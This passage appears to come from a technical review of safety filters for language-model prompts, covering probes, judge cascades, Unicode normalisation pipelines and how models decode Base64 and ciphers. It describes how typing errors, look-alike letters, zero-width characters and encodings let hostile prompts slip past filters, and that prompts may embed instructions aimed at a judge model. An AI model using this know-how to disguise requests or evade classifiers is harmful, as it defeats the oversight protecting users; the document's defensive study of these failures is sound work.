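Reading the whole message almost eliminates the loss when there are only a few errors. When errors appear throughout, an equal average gives damaged tokens the same weight as the rest, while the last two designs can give them less. The improvement in this case came from reading more positions, since a more complex classifier that read only the last position lost 12.5 points, slightly more than the simple one.

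In another repair, the team kept the probe's design but added random combinations of typing slips to its training messages. This raised the true positive rate on altered text from 85.4% to 93.84%, recovering about 70% of the loss, without hurting performance on ordinary text. But even when messages contained a single kind of slip that had appeared in training, the probe caught only 93.8% to 98.0% of those it should have flagged. The developer also has to anticipate the kinds of error users will make.

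The most effective repair for a single-position probe relies on the change fading. The system adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and the probe reads the activations at the end of that text, once they have mostly settled. The added text doesn't have to affect the answer. A language model keeps its intermediate results for every token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The system can continue from that cache with the added text, take the reading, discard the continuation and let the model answer the original message.

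A probe trained and read this way caught 98.65% of hostile messages with typing errors and 99.26% of those without. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for one request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

| Hostile prompts missed out of 10,000 | Ordinary text | Text with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 260 | 1,460 |
| Trained on altered text | 246 | 616 |
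| Read after the added text | 74 | 135 |

The probes did well on familiar sources of text but far worse, even without typos, when David and colleagues left one of the 29 collections out of training and tested on it. On the seven collections that contained both hostile and harmless messages, the original design caught an average of 38.9% of hostile messages at 1% false positives, and the version with added text caught 47.2%. Typing errors lowered these averages by 3.5 and 4.5 points, respectively. On average, a new source of text caused a much bigger loss than typing errors did, and the added text recovered only a small part of it.

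The probe tests also used only one model, so the angles in the other two models don't establish that their probes would lose as much. The tests did not include people who adapted their messages after learning how the filter worked.

### Using the main model as its own filter

Developers can remove the differences in tokenizer and capacity by having the main model check the prompt before answering it. In the cipher experiments, Youstra and colleagues asked the retrained model to check its own input. It caught between 87% and nearly all of the harmful requests, depending on the cipher, while the lightweight filter caught almost none.

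The most immediate objection to having a language model judge every prompt is the computing it requires. A cascade avoids most of this by scoring each prompt with a probe and sending only the uncertain cases to the judge. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built needs about a fiftieth of the computing that their judge needs alone. But if typing errors give a hostile prompt a confidently low probe score, the prompt never reaches the judge.

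Trust is a harder problem. Youstra and colleagues point out that an attacker who can retrain a model can also choose training data that undermines its self-check. Even without retraining, a hostile prompt may contain instructions meant for the judge. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter is as powerful as the model, the developer needs some assurance that the filter's judgment is good, which the developer already lacked for the model.

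A model checking itself may also repeat its own mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues got better results by combining a probe on the main model with a small separate classifier than by using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's scores than those of another separate classifier did. This suggests that a filter works better when it uses both the main model's processing of the text and a second classifier that can make different mistakes.

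### Relying on the model to refuse

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still refuse one that gets past the filter. If it can interpret the altered text well enough to carry out the request, it should also be able to refuse it.

A model that can read altered text may still not refuse a harmful request written that way, because the two abilities come from different training. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, including errors and unusual formats, while refusal training covers a much narrower set of examples. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, note that a transformed request may be in a form the model has had less safety training on. Kramár and colleagues consider current refusal training too unreliable to be the only protection.

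Typing errors can change whether a model refuses, in either direction. David and colleagues compared 294 pairs of clean and misspelled hostile prompts, with both light and heavy misspelling, and the model's decision changed in 27 of them. It switched to refusing in 12 pairs and to complying in 15. The decision stayed the same in the other 267, so refusal remained useful, but it didn't depend only on what the prompt requested.

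Refusal is best treated as a second layer of protection. Suppose a filter misses 1,460 of 10,000 altered hostile prompts, and the model would wrongly comply with 5% of the 10,000 if it received them all. If the failures are independent, 73 prompts get through both layers. If they tend to happen on the same prompts, up to 500 could get through. The same alteration can cause both failures, so multiplying the two rates can underestimate the risk. Timm and colleagues recommend several safeguards that examine the input, the model's reasoning and its output, and compare this to building a plane that can land safely after losing an engine.

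### Text too altered for the model

Heavy alteration also degrades the model's performance. If a prompt is altered so much that the model can't answer it usefully, it matters less that the filter missed it.

Disguising requests and replies can lower a model's performance. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of doing this on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model kept roughly 15% of its margin over guessing with the first method and 49% with the second. These methods did more than change characters, so the results don't show how much a misspelling alone would lower the score.

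The difference between the two methods weakens the objection. Some alterations harm the model's understanding much less than others, and the light typing errors in the probe experiment barely affected it. Obfuscation works only if the alterations defeat the filter before they stop the model from understanding the text.

A simple calculation shows why moderate changes can be the most troublesome. Let *D* be the share of hostile prompts that the filter catches at a given level of alteration, and *C* the share of tasks that the model can still do. If the two are independent, the share that passes with its task intact is

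(1 − *D*) × *C*

The figures below are invented.

| Alteration | Filter catches | Current model can do the task | Passes with task intact | Better model can do the task | Passes with task intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 3% | 100% | 3% |
| Light | 85% | 95% | 14% | 99% | 15% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 25% | 90% | 45% |
| Heavy | 10% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 54% |

The objection is right that heavy alteration is self-defeating with the current model, but with the better model it becomes the largest problem, even though the filter hasn't changed.

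### Better models behind a fixed filter

Based on the table, a fixed filter may fall behind as models improve. This is an inference from two observations, that larger models usually recover altered words better and that a filter's ability stays the same until someone updates it. None of these studies tested one unchanged filter in front of a series of stronger models. Youstra and colleagues also found that the gap between reasoning in plain text and reasoning in cipher shrank as they moved to larger models.

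Several things could stop the gap from growing. Heavily altered text looks unusual, so a filter may be able to flag it without understanding it. Developers can also rebuild filters from newer models. Anthropic moved from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5 as the basis of its larger classifier between two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues describe. A probe trained on a stronger model can use that model's internal representations, but the old probe's weights fit the old model's activations, so developers must train a new probe for each new model and test it on altered text.

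## Normalising letters and whitespace before the filter reads them

Instead of retraining a filter to read altered text, a developer can clean the text first. A normaliser is a program *N* that rewrites the variants of a text into one standard form, so the filter scores *N*(*x*) instead of *x*. It doesn't have to recover the original exactly. It only has to turn the altered prompt and the unaltered one into the same text:

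*N*(*T*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*)

If a normaliser turns an original prompt and its altered version into the same text, the filter gives both the same score. A program that deleted every character would also achieve this, so the normalised text, *N*(*x*), has to keep what the filter needs for its decision. For a trained filter, it also has to resemble ordinary writing, because that is what the training data contained. Both requirements become harder to meet as the normaliser merges more variants.

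### Unicode's four normalisation forms

Unicode text needs normalising even when nobody is hiding anything, because some characters have more than one encoding. Software can store é as one code point (U+00E9) or as a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0301). The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between such variants.

Canonical equivalence covers encodings of the same character that should always look and behave alike, such as the two versions of é, or the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers versions that may look or behave differently. Examples are 2 and the superscript ², an ordinary space and a no-break space, and g and the full-width ｇ, which takes up as much room as a Chinese character.

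The normalisation algorithm has up to three steps:

1. Replace each composite character with its parts, and repeat until no character can be broken down further.
2. Put the combining marks that follow each letter into a fixed order.
3. Merge letters and marks back into single characters where the standard allows it.

NFD (D for decomposition) stops after the second step, and NFC (C for composition) includes the third. NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps, but their first step also replaces compatibility variants. The K stands for compatibility because C already stands for composition.

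Suppose a text contains Ḋ, a D with a dot above, followed by a combining dot below. The first step gives D, dot above, dot below. The second swaps the two dots. The third merges the D with the dot below into Ḍ and leaves the dot above as a separate mark. The steps would produce the same code points if the writer had typed the dots in the other order.

| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
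| Å (U+00C5) | A + ring | Å | A + ring | Å |
| Gothic 𝔗 (U+1D517) | 𝔗 | 𝔗 | T | T |
| Full-width ｇ | ｇ | ｇ | g | g |
| No-break space | unchanged | unchanged | space | space |
| Superscript ² | ² | ² | 2 | 2 |
| Cyrillic а | а | а | а | а |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The first two rows follow examples from *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a software library for checking automatic transcriptions. Moe and Roald expect NFC to suit most research because it doesn't change how the text looks. NFKC is more useful for a filter because it converts full-width letters, decorative alphabets and unusual spaces to their ordinary forms in one pass.

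NFKC does not change the characters in the last two rows. Unicode treats Cyrillic а as a different letter from Latin a, not a variant of it, so none of the forms merges them. Unicode also defines no replacement for the zero-width space. None of the forms changes plain ASCII, the 128 basic characters that include the unaccented English letters and the digits, so "gardne", "g4rden" and "gar den" all stay the same.

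### Look-alikes and skeletons

To undo look-alikes, a normaliser needs a list of them. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, called confusables.txt, with its security standard. This confusables table maps each character to a prototype, one or more characters that represent its shape. Cyrillic с and a similar Coptic letter both map to Latin c, and œ maps to o followed by e. The August 2026 version of the standard uses the table to compute a string's skeleton:

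1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove characters that normally have no visible form of their own, such as the zero-width space.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again.

For text that includes Hebrew or Arabic, the full procedure first arranges the characters in the order in which a screen would show them. Two strings *X* and *Y* count as confusable if their skeletons are the same:

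skeleton(*X*) = skeleton(*Y*)

The word "garden" has the skeleton "garden" whether it is spelled with a Latin a or a Cyrillic а. If someone already has the Latin version as a user name, a website can compare skeletons and refuse the Cyrillic one.

The Unicode Consortium made skeletons for comparing identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, and says they should "definitely not be used" to normalise them. A skeleton replaces both capital I and the digit 1 with l, so "Illinois" becomes "lllinois" and "In 1911" becomes "ln l9ll". This does no harm in a comparison, because both strings are changed in the same way and nobody has to read the result. But skeletons are a poor way to prepare prompts for a classifier that learned from ordinary English, because it would have to judge text like "ln l9ll".

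The table is also deliberately broad. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the table treats all three as confusable. It therefore merges the dotless Turkish ı with i, although the two look the same only under an accent. The mappings can change between versions, so anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them after an update. The four normalisation forms don't have this problem, because the Consortium guarantees that their results for existing characters won't change in future versions.

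A pattern-list filter could use skeletons as intended, by comparing the skeleton of each word in the prompt with those of the stored words. A trained classifier does better with a shorter table that leaves ordinary Latin letters and digits unchanged. Moe and Roald point to a second Unicode list, intentional.txt, which contains only characters that often look identical within one typeface.

### One sentence through a pipeline

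The sentence "Our garden covers 30 m² and opens at noon." has a no-break space between the number and the unit, where careful typists often put one. The altered version below has full-width letters in the first word, a Cyrillic а in "garden", a zero-width space in "covers", a doubled space after "and", and spaces inside "noon". [ZW] stands for the zero-width space and [NB] for the no-break space.

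```
Altered  Ｏｕｒ gаrden co[ZW]vers 30[NB]m² and  opens at n o o n.
Step 1   Our gаrden co[ZW]vers 30 m2 and  opens at n o o n.
Step 2   Our gаrden covers 30 m2 and  opens at n o o n.
Step 3   Our garden covers 30 m2 and  opens at n o o n.
Step 4   Our garden covers 30 m2 and opens at n o o n.
Step 5   Our garden covers 30 m2 and opens at noon.
```

Step 1 applies NFKC. It repairs the first word and replaces the no-break space, but it also turns m², which was in the original, into m2. The unaltered sentence would lose its superscript too, so both versions still end up identical. This loss is probably acceptable in a filter, but others are worse. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, and 2¼ into 21⁄4, which looks like twenty-one quarters.

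Step 2 deletes format characters, the Unicode category that includes zero-width spaces, joiners, soft hyphens and marks that control text direction. This also removes line-break hints from Thai text and splits some combined emoji into separate ones.

In step 3, a short table maps look-alikes to Latin letters, but it would also turn the Russian сор into "cop". A more careful rule maps a look-alike such as Cyrillic а only if the rest of the word is in Latin letters. That protects Russian words but would leave "ѕсоре" unchanged, because every letter in it is Cyrillic.

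Step 4 replaces each run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with one space. Paragraphs, tables and the indentation of computer code disappear.

Step 5 joins any run of three or more single letters with spaces between them. It repairs "n o o n" but also turns "vitamins A B C" into "vitamins ABC". If the writer had spaced out two words in a row, as in "a t n o o n", the rule would produce "atnoon", and a program would need a dictionary to find where one word ends and the next begins.

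The pipeline doesn't touch misspellings or digits used as letters, and an encoded span passes through it still encoded.

### Order and repetition

The order of the steps affects the result, most clearly where NFKC and the confusables table disagree. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by the software developer paultendo, documents these conflicts for Unicode 16. The long s of old printing, as in "Congreſs", looks like an f, so the confusables table maps it to f, while NFKC maps it to s, the letter it represents. The other 30 characters are 16 decorative versions of capital I and seven each of the digits 0 and 1.

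If NFKC runs first, it turns these characters into ordinary letters and digits before the program consults the table of look-alikes, and they stay that way as long as the table leaves ordinary I, 0 and 1 alone. If the program applies the table first, "Congreſs" becomes "Congrefs" instead of "Congress". By the developer's count, a website that checks names after applying NFKC needs only about 613 of the table's roughly 6,565 entries, including eight that the developer added.

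Greek letters are another reason to run NFKC first. Unicode has a bold mathematical alpha as well as an ordinary one. If a short table that maps only the ordinary α to a ran first, it would miss the bold one. NFKC would then turn the bold alpha into an ordinary α, which would stay in the text.

Lowercasing can also interfere with replacing look-alike letters. The Cyrillic capital Н looks like a Latin H, but its lowercase form н doesn't look like h, so a program that lowercases the text first loses the resemblance. Replacing look-alikes first also fails with the full Unicode table, because a capital I becomes l (lowercase L) before the program can turn it into i.

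A writer who puts spaces between the letters of two words may leave a wider gap between the words, as in "a t&nbsp;&nbsp;n o o n". Step 4 above would remove that wider gap before step 5 could use it to separate the words, so a better pipeline rejoins the letters first.

Deleting a character can also undo earlier normalisation. The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalised strings may produce one that is not normalised. For example, if one string ends in "a" and the next starts with a combining acute accent, the two should merge into "á". Deleting a zero-width space between an "a" and an accent also puts them side by side, so a pipeline that deletes characters should apply NFC again at the end.

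A normaliser is idempotent if a second run changes nothing:

*N*(*N*(*x*)) = *N*(*x*)

All four Unicode normalisation forms are idempotent, meaning that a second run changes nothing. Replacing each pair of spaces with one space isn't, because four spaces become two on the first run and one on the second. A chain of idempotent steps can also fail to be idempotent. If the normaliser replaces α with a before it converts bold letters to plain ones, the bold alpha becomes α on the first run and a on the second. When two parts of a system each normalise the text, they may then pass on different versions of it. Developers can easily check for this problem by running the normaliser twice on a large sample and listing every text that changes the second time.

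### A test on a Polish safety classifier

The most direct evidence for normalising a filter's input comes from *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a small trained classifier that checks Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its normaliser maps Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes to Latin letters, rejoins spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and converts digits that replace letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

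The team altered 520 test prompts in six ways and ran the classifier on them with and without the normaliser. They used two measures. The first, F1, combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are right) with the true positive rate *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro F1 is the average of this score over the five categories, weighted equally. The second measure is the share of the classifier's decisions that differed from its decisions on the unaltered prompts.

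| Average over six kinds of change | Macro F1 | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompts | 0.496 | – |
| Altered, without normaliser | 0.405 | 8.7% |
| Altered, with normaliser | 0.473 | 3.0% |

Normalising the text recovered 6.9 points of macro F1, about three quarters of the loss caused by the alterations. Out of 2,600 decisions (520 prompts, five categories each), the number changed by the alterations fell from about 226 to 78. After normalising, look-alike letters changed no decisions. Recovery was less complete when a prompt combined several kinds of alteration.

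Górski and colleagues call the test a partly closed loop because the normaliser reversed edits they had made themselves. The classifier had also seen three of the six kinds of edit in training. The results show that the method works on known kinds of change, but they don't show that it would withstand someone who searched the normaliser for gaps.

The test also couldn't measure false alarms, because all 520 prompts were harmful in at least one category. A normaliser that garbled harmless Polish text and made the classifier flag it would have scored just as well. Macro F1 is also unreliable here because it gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The share of changed decisions doesn't have that weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

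The team chose not to reverse edits that removed the marks from Polish letters, because the original word can be ambiguous. For example, "sąd" (court) becomes "sad" (orchard), and a program can't determine which one the writer meant. The classifier still handled such text fairly well, changing 2.6% of its decisions.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Four papers from October 2026 measure the effect of normalising text more thoroughly on AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, not whether a request is harmful. Many of these detectors use the probability that a language model gives to each token, so a change in how the text splits into tokens affects them directly. The papers' figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on an input filter, though the same fragmentation affects both kinds of classifier.

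*NormDetect* (2026) measured how many extra tokens altered characters produce. Normalising cut the average length of documents with look-alike letters from 489 tokens to 327, and of those with zero-width characters from 506 to 279. The detector it tested caught 75.5% of unedited machine-written documents, but only 4.2% of those with look-alike letters and 2.0% of those with zero-width characters. Normalising raised these rates to 56.3% and 62.0%. The detector wrongly flagged seven of 7,521 human-written documents both before and after normalising.

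NFKC alone isn't enough to handle look-alike letters. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that these letters got 41% of machine-written samples past a detector. Applying NFKC left the figure at 41%, as expected from the rules above, while replacing the look-alikes using a small table cut it to 2%. They tested only one detector, on English text.

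#### A short table or the full one

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared a hand-made table of 47 pairs with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's table that map to ASCII. They used nine detectors and two collections of English documents, RAID and DetectRL.

| | 47 pairs | Full Unicode table |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes restored, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Look-alikes restored, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
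| Unaltered documents changed, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered documents changed, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Detection of texts with look-alikes after cleaning, as a share of normal (RAID) | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on unaltered text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Shill and Nandi conclude that the larger table is worse. It restores more letters but also rewrites far more unaltered documents, partly because it turns capital I into l.

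Two details weaken the case for the short table. It covers almost exactly the characters that RAID's alterations use, so its 99.3% was almost guaranteed. On DetectRL, whose alterations it wasn't built for, it missed more than a third of the look-alikes. The full-table setting also repaired added spaces, which the short table alone did not, so it apparently included a whitespace step. With such a step added to the short table, false alarms increased for one detector instead of none, still fewer than the four detectors affected by the full table.

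The best choice is probably a compromise between the two tables, one that covers other alphabets widely but leaves ordinary Latin letters and digits unchanged. None of these papers compared such a table with the other two.

Shill and Nandi also altered documents written by people, which most earlier tests had not done. One detector, set to flag about 1% of ordinary human writing, flagged 98.5% of human documents containing zero-width characters, but only 1.0% after cleaning. Cleaning restored 97% of these documents byte for byte, and the rest differed only because NFKC had changed characters in the original. Copying and pasting can introduce zero-width characters by accident, so normalising also protects people who didn't add them on purpose.

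#### Normalising in use but not in training

A developer can also normalise the documents used to train a classifier. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained one detector on raw text and another on normalised text, then tested each on both raw and normalised documents. The table shows the detectors' true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Raw test text | Normalised test text |
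|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw text | 93.78% | 96.57% |
| Trained on normalised text | 79.48% | 94.52% |

Normalising the test text helped both detectors, especially the one trained on normalised text, which contained none of these alterations. That detector's detection rate rose from 11% to 97% for documents with look-alike characters and from 1% to 97% for those with zero-width spaces, matching its rate for unaltered text.

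Normalising the training text seems to hurt the detector because it leaves fewer different examples and none of the altered ones. RAID contains many altered copies of each document, and normalising turns some of those copies back into the original. In a sample of 1,892 rows, only 1,223 different texts remained after normalising, a loss of 35.4%.

The evidence for normalising text when the detector is in use is stronger than the evidence against normalising it during training. Each row of the table describes a single trained detector, so chance differences between training runs can explain a gap between rows but not a gain within one. When Mady and colleagues trained one configuration three times, its true positive rate varied by 10.7 points. The 14.3-point gap between rows on raw text is larger than that, but the 2.1-point gap on normalised text could easily be due to chance.

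Normalising the input changed almost nothing on two other collections, which had no altered characters, so it appears to have almost no downside for plain English. But the team's pipeline also strips accents, and they leave open whether their method would work in languages with other alphabets.

### What normalising does to legitimate text

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Both turn a script ℋ into an ordinary H, though the two can stand for different things in mathematics. Later steps in a pipeline do more damage, mostly to people who don't write in English.

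Invisible joiners are the hardest characters to normalise because some languages use them in ordinary spelling. In Persian, the usual spelling of "mi-ravam" (I go) contains a zero-width non-joiner, although informal writers often omit it or type a space. The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka contains a zero-width joiner. The Unicode Consortium notes that the name is still legible without its space but looks unacceptable without the joiner.

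Removing joiners from a language model's training text can have a lasting effect on the model. For translation into Sinhala, *Beyond Vanilla Fine-Tuning* (2025) used a model whose original training text had spaces in place of joiners. Correcting this would have required retraining the model, so the team wrote a program that put joiners back into its translations where two common letter forms needed them.

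Rules for removing joiners can depend on the writing system. *grapheme-kit* (2026), a set of tools for Tamil and Sinhala, removes joiners from Tamil, which rarely needs them, and has separate rules for Sinhala. The Unicode Consortium offers a more general rule for identifiers, which allows a joiner only where it normally changes how the letters around it look. A filter following this rule would keep a zero-width non-joiner between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect, but remove one between two Latin letters. It would need a further exception for emoji.

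Look-alike letters cause trouble within languages as well as between them. Arabic and Persian have separate code points for similar forms of the letters kaf and yeh, and Persian texts often mix the two. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) recommends choosing a rule and documenting it. Kazakh Cyrillic includes і and һ, which look like Latin i and h, so a look-alike table built for English would damage ordinary Kazakh words. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a collection of 5,717 Kazakh prompts for testing model safety, uses much milder cleaning rules, which apply NFC, single spaces and standard punctuation.

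Mild normalisation can improve the processing of such languages. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) reports an experiment in which a program that analyses grammar encountered two encodings of the same dotted letters. Applying NFKC to the training and test text raised the program's score by 0.29 points to 87.38, which removed about 2% of its errors with almost no extra work. Stripping marks, however, made an Arabic example harder for mBERT to read, because it left three words that the model's tokenizer could only replace with its "unknown" marker.

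Names and codes need exceptions even in English. Stripping accent marks turns the surname Muñoz into Munoz, and a rule that replaces 4 with a would turn "A4 paper" into "Aa paper". The protected categories in the Baszta normaliser deal with part of this problem. For computer code, it is safest to skip the whitespace steps, since NFKC alone does not change code written entirely in ASCII.

### Which version the main model should receive

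A filter can tolerate some damage to the text because it only has to produce a verdict, but the same damage can spoil the main model's answer to the user. Normalising can turn "2¼" into "21⁄4", so a model asked how much flour to use for half of a recipe that needs 2¼ cups may get the sum wrong. If someone pastes in a web address with a Cyrillic а and asks whether it is genuine, changing that letter to a Latin a removes the evidence the model needs.

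There are still good reasons to give the model the normalised text. The filter and the model then process the same characters, which removes one reason they might interpret a prompt differently. The model may also answer better. In the earlier experiment with invisible characters, deleting those characters would have restored the original questions, on which the models did far better. If a hostile prompt passes the filter, the model may be more likely to refuse it in ordinary spelling, because most of its safety training used ordinary spelling. However, normalising the text would also make a hostile request easier to carry out if the model didn't refuse.

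Keeping two copies of the text avoids most of the damage. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans up the text of scanned books, does this. Its soft normalisation applies NFC and removes zero-width spaces but keeps everything a reader can see. Its hard normalisation also applies NFKC, simplifies quotation marks and puts the text on a single line. The project publishes only the soft version and uses the hard one to find duplicates. A chatbot could likewise send the model a lightly cleaned prompt and the filter a heavily cleaned one.

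The filter would then be judging a text that the model never receives. If the normaliser misreads something, as when it turns сор into "cop", the verdict applies to the wrong words. To guard against this, the filter can score both copies and flag the prompt if either score reaches the threshold:

*s*(*x*) ≥ τ or *s*(*N*(*x*)) ≥ τ

The false positive rate of this combined check is at most the sum of the two separate rates. If each is 1%, the total can't exceed 2%, and the developer can raise the threshold to lower it. The second score takes extra computation only when normalising changes the prompt. Normalising with the short table of look-alikes changed 2.8% of Shill and Nandi's unaltered RAID documents.

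A probe can't easily use this arrangement, because it works from whichever version the main model receives. Scoring a second copy would require running the main model again, which would use up much of the computation the probe saves.

The developer also has to know whether the main model's tokenizer normalises text itself. Some tokenizers apply NFC, NFD or NFKC, according to Altıntaş and colleagues. If the tokenizer uses NFKC, the model receives ordinary letters even when the filter received full-width ones. Older security software had a similar weakness in 2007, when full-width characters got past security checks, according to *Unicode issues*, a guide for programmers. If any later part of the system normalises the text, the filter needs to apply at least the same rules before it decides.

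## How models read encoded spans and filters decode them

Normalising letters and spaces does not change an encoded span. A word with one look-alike letter keeps pieces of the original, which a model can join through word recovery. "Z2FyZGVu", the Base64 form of "garden", contains no such pieces, so a reader has to decode the string or already know that it encodes "garden".

### Three schemes worked by hand

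Base64 rewrites bytes three at a time. "Hi!" is three bytes long, so it fills one group exactly:

1. Write the bytes in binary. H is 72, i is 105 and ! is 33, which gives 01001000 01101001 00100001.
2. Cut the same 24 bits into four groups of six: 010010 000110 100100 100001.
3. Read each group as a number: 18, 6, 36, 33.
4. Look up each number in a list of 64 characters: A to Z (0 to 25), a to z (26 to 51), the digits (52 to 61), then + and /. The result is SGkh.

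When the last group has fewer than three bytes, a Base64 encoder fills the gap with zeros and marks it with equals signs, so "Hi" becomes SGk= and "H" becomes SA==. A decoder reverses the encoding steps.

Base64's six-bit groups don't line up with the bytes of the original text. In SGkh, the encoding of "Hi!", the G holds the last two bits of H and the first four of i. The same letter can therefore produce different characters depending on its position, and adding a space before "garden" changes its encoding from Z2FyZGVu to IGdhcmRlbg==. A pattern list that stored only one encoded form of a word would miss the word in most positions.

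Web addresses use percent-encoding for characters they can't contain directly. It replaces each byte with a percent sign and the byte's two hexadecimal digits, so a space is always %20. An alphabet shift is simpler. It leaves word lengths and punctuation unchanged, and doubled letters stay doubled. The best-known version, ROT13, moves each letter 13 places, so applying it twice restores the original.

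| | Base64 | Percent-encoding | Alphabet shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi!" becomes | SGkh | %48%69%21 | Ij! (one place) |
| Smallest unit to decode | 3 bytes | 1 byte | 1 letter |
| Length of 300 English characters | 400 | up to 900 | 300 |
| What the decoder has to know | A published list of 64 characters | Hexadecimal digits | The size of the shift |

### How a model learns to decode

Developers don't have to teach a model these schemes on purpose. Florian Hartmann argues in *LLMs Understand Base64* (2024) that models probably learn Base64 because many web pages contain it, and knowing the scheme helps a model predict them.

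If that is right, models should do better on common schemes than on rare ones. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) estimated how common each alphabet shift is by searching a large collection of web text for names such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" and discarding false matches. ROT13 was by far the most common, because some internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked three models to decode seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 shift ciphers. Accuracy fell as the shift grew and rose again between 20 and 25, where counting forwards takes fewer steps than counting back, which suggests that the models count through the alphabet. But accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps even when counting in the shorter direction, and this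 suggests that the models also rely on memory.

GPT-4 scored zero for most shift sizes when it did not write out the steps. When it decoded one letter at a time in writing, it averaged 32%, and it was nearly perfect when the same puzzle used numbers instead of letters. Its accuracy also rose from 26% to 70% as the hidden string became more probable. This suggests that GPT-4 was not only counting letters, since counting would work equally well on "mariner" and a nonsense string.

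There is a little evidence about what happens inside the network. *ALICE* (2025) trained a network on substitution puzzles and found that its early layers worked mostly on single letters and its later layers on word-like sequences. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) trained a model to write its reasoning in ROT13 and recovered the English words from its intermediate and late layers. This is only indirect evidence about how models read encoded text, because the model was writing ROT13 rather than reading it.

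### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) was the broadest test of that year, with 2,358 problems made by encrypting 262 invented records in each of nine ciphers. The model received three pairs of plain and encrypted text, had to infer the rule, and scored only if every character of its answer was right.

| Exact answers (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (November 2024) |
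|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 26.5 |
| Reversed text | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 15.3 |
| Vigenère (the shift changes from letter to letter) | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average of nine ciphers | 45.1 | 40.6 | 25.9 | 6.4 |

Longer texts were harder for most models. o1's score fell from 47.6% on records averaging 70 characters to 34.4% on records averaging 182, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed. Much of the difficulty was in working out the cipher's rule. When Li and colleagues told the models which cipher was used, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, gained 31.8 points, compared with 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

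Some of the correct answers were partly guesses. The models often decoded part of a text and filled in the rest with words that fit, sometimes using a synonym of the right word. On 40 highly predictable texts, adding noise to the originals cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 59.2% to 25.1%. A good guess may be enough to understand a message, but not to check exactly what it contains.

*Base64Bench*, from autumn 2025, tested how well models could encode and decode 1,700 strings without written reasoning or tools. The strings were of 34 types, from everyday words to imitation passwords and keys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7% and GPT-5 65.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6% when answers only had to be 95% similar, so many of its failures were off by a few characters.

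The same model perfectly decoded 58% of random strings about 130 characters long. It can't have memorised those strings, and the benchmark's author concludes that the larger models have learned something like the algorithm. But each group of four characters can be decoded independently, so a model might instead have memorised a very large number of short groups, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

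Longer strings are harder to decode because each character is another chance for an error. If a model gets each character right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it decodes a string of *n* characters correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. A success rate of 58% at 130 characters implies a *p* of about 99.6%, which gives a success rate of 3% or 4% at 800 characters. That fits the benchmark, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model to decode any random strings of 800 characters or more.

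By 2026, small models could read short messages in common encoding schemes with few errors. In a control test from *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each recovered at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 of 56 hexadecimal ones. This task was easier than CipherBank's because the models were told which scheme to expect and the scoring ignored capitals and punctuation.

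Schemes that a model has to work out for itself remain harder to read. *Rashid* (2026) replaced the alphabets of several languages with unknown substitutes, and the model it tested kept guessing English when the hidden language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

### Decoding before inspection

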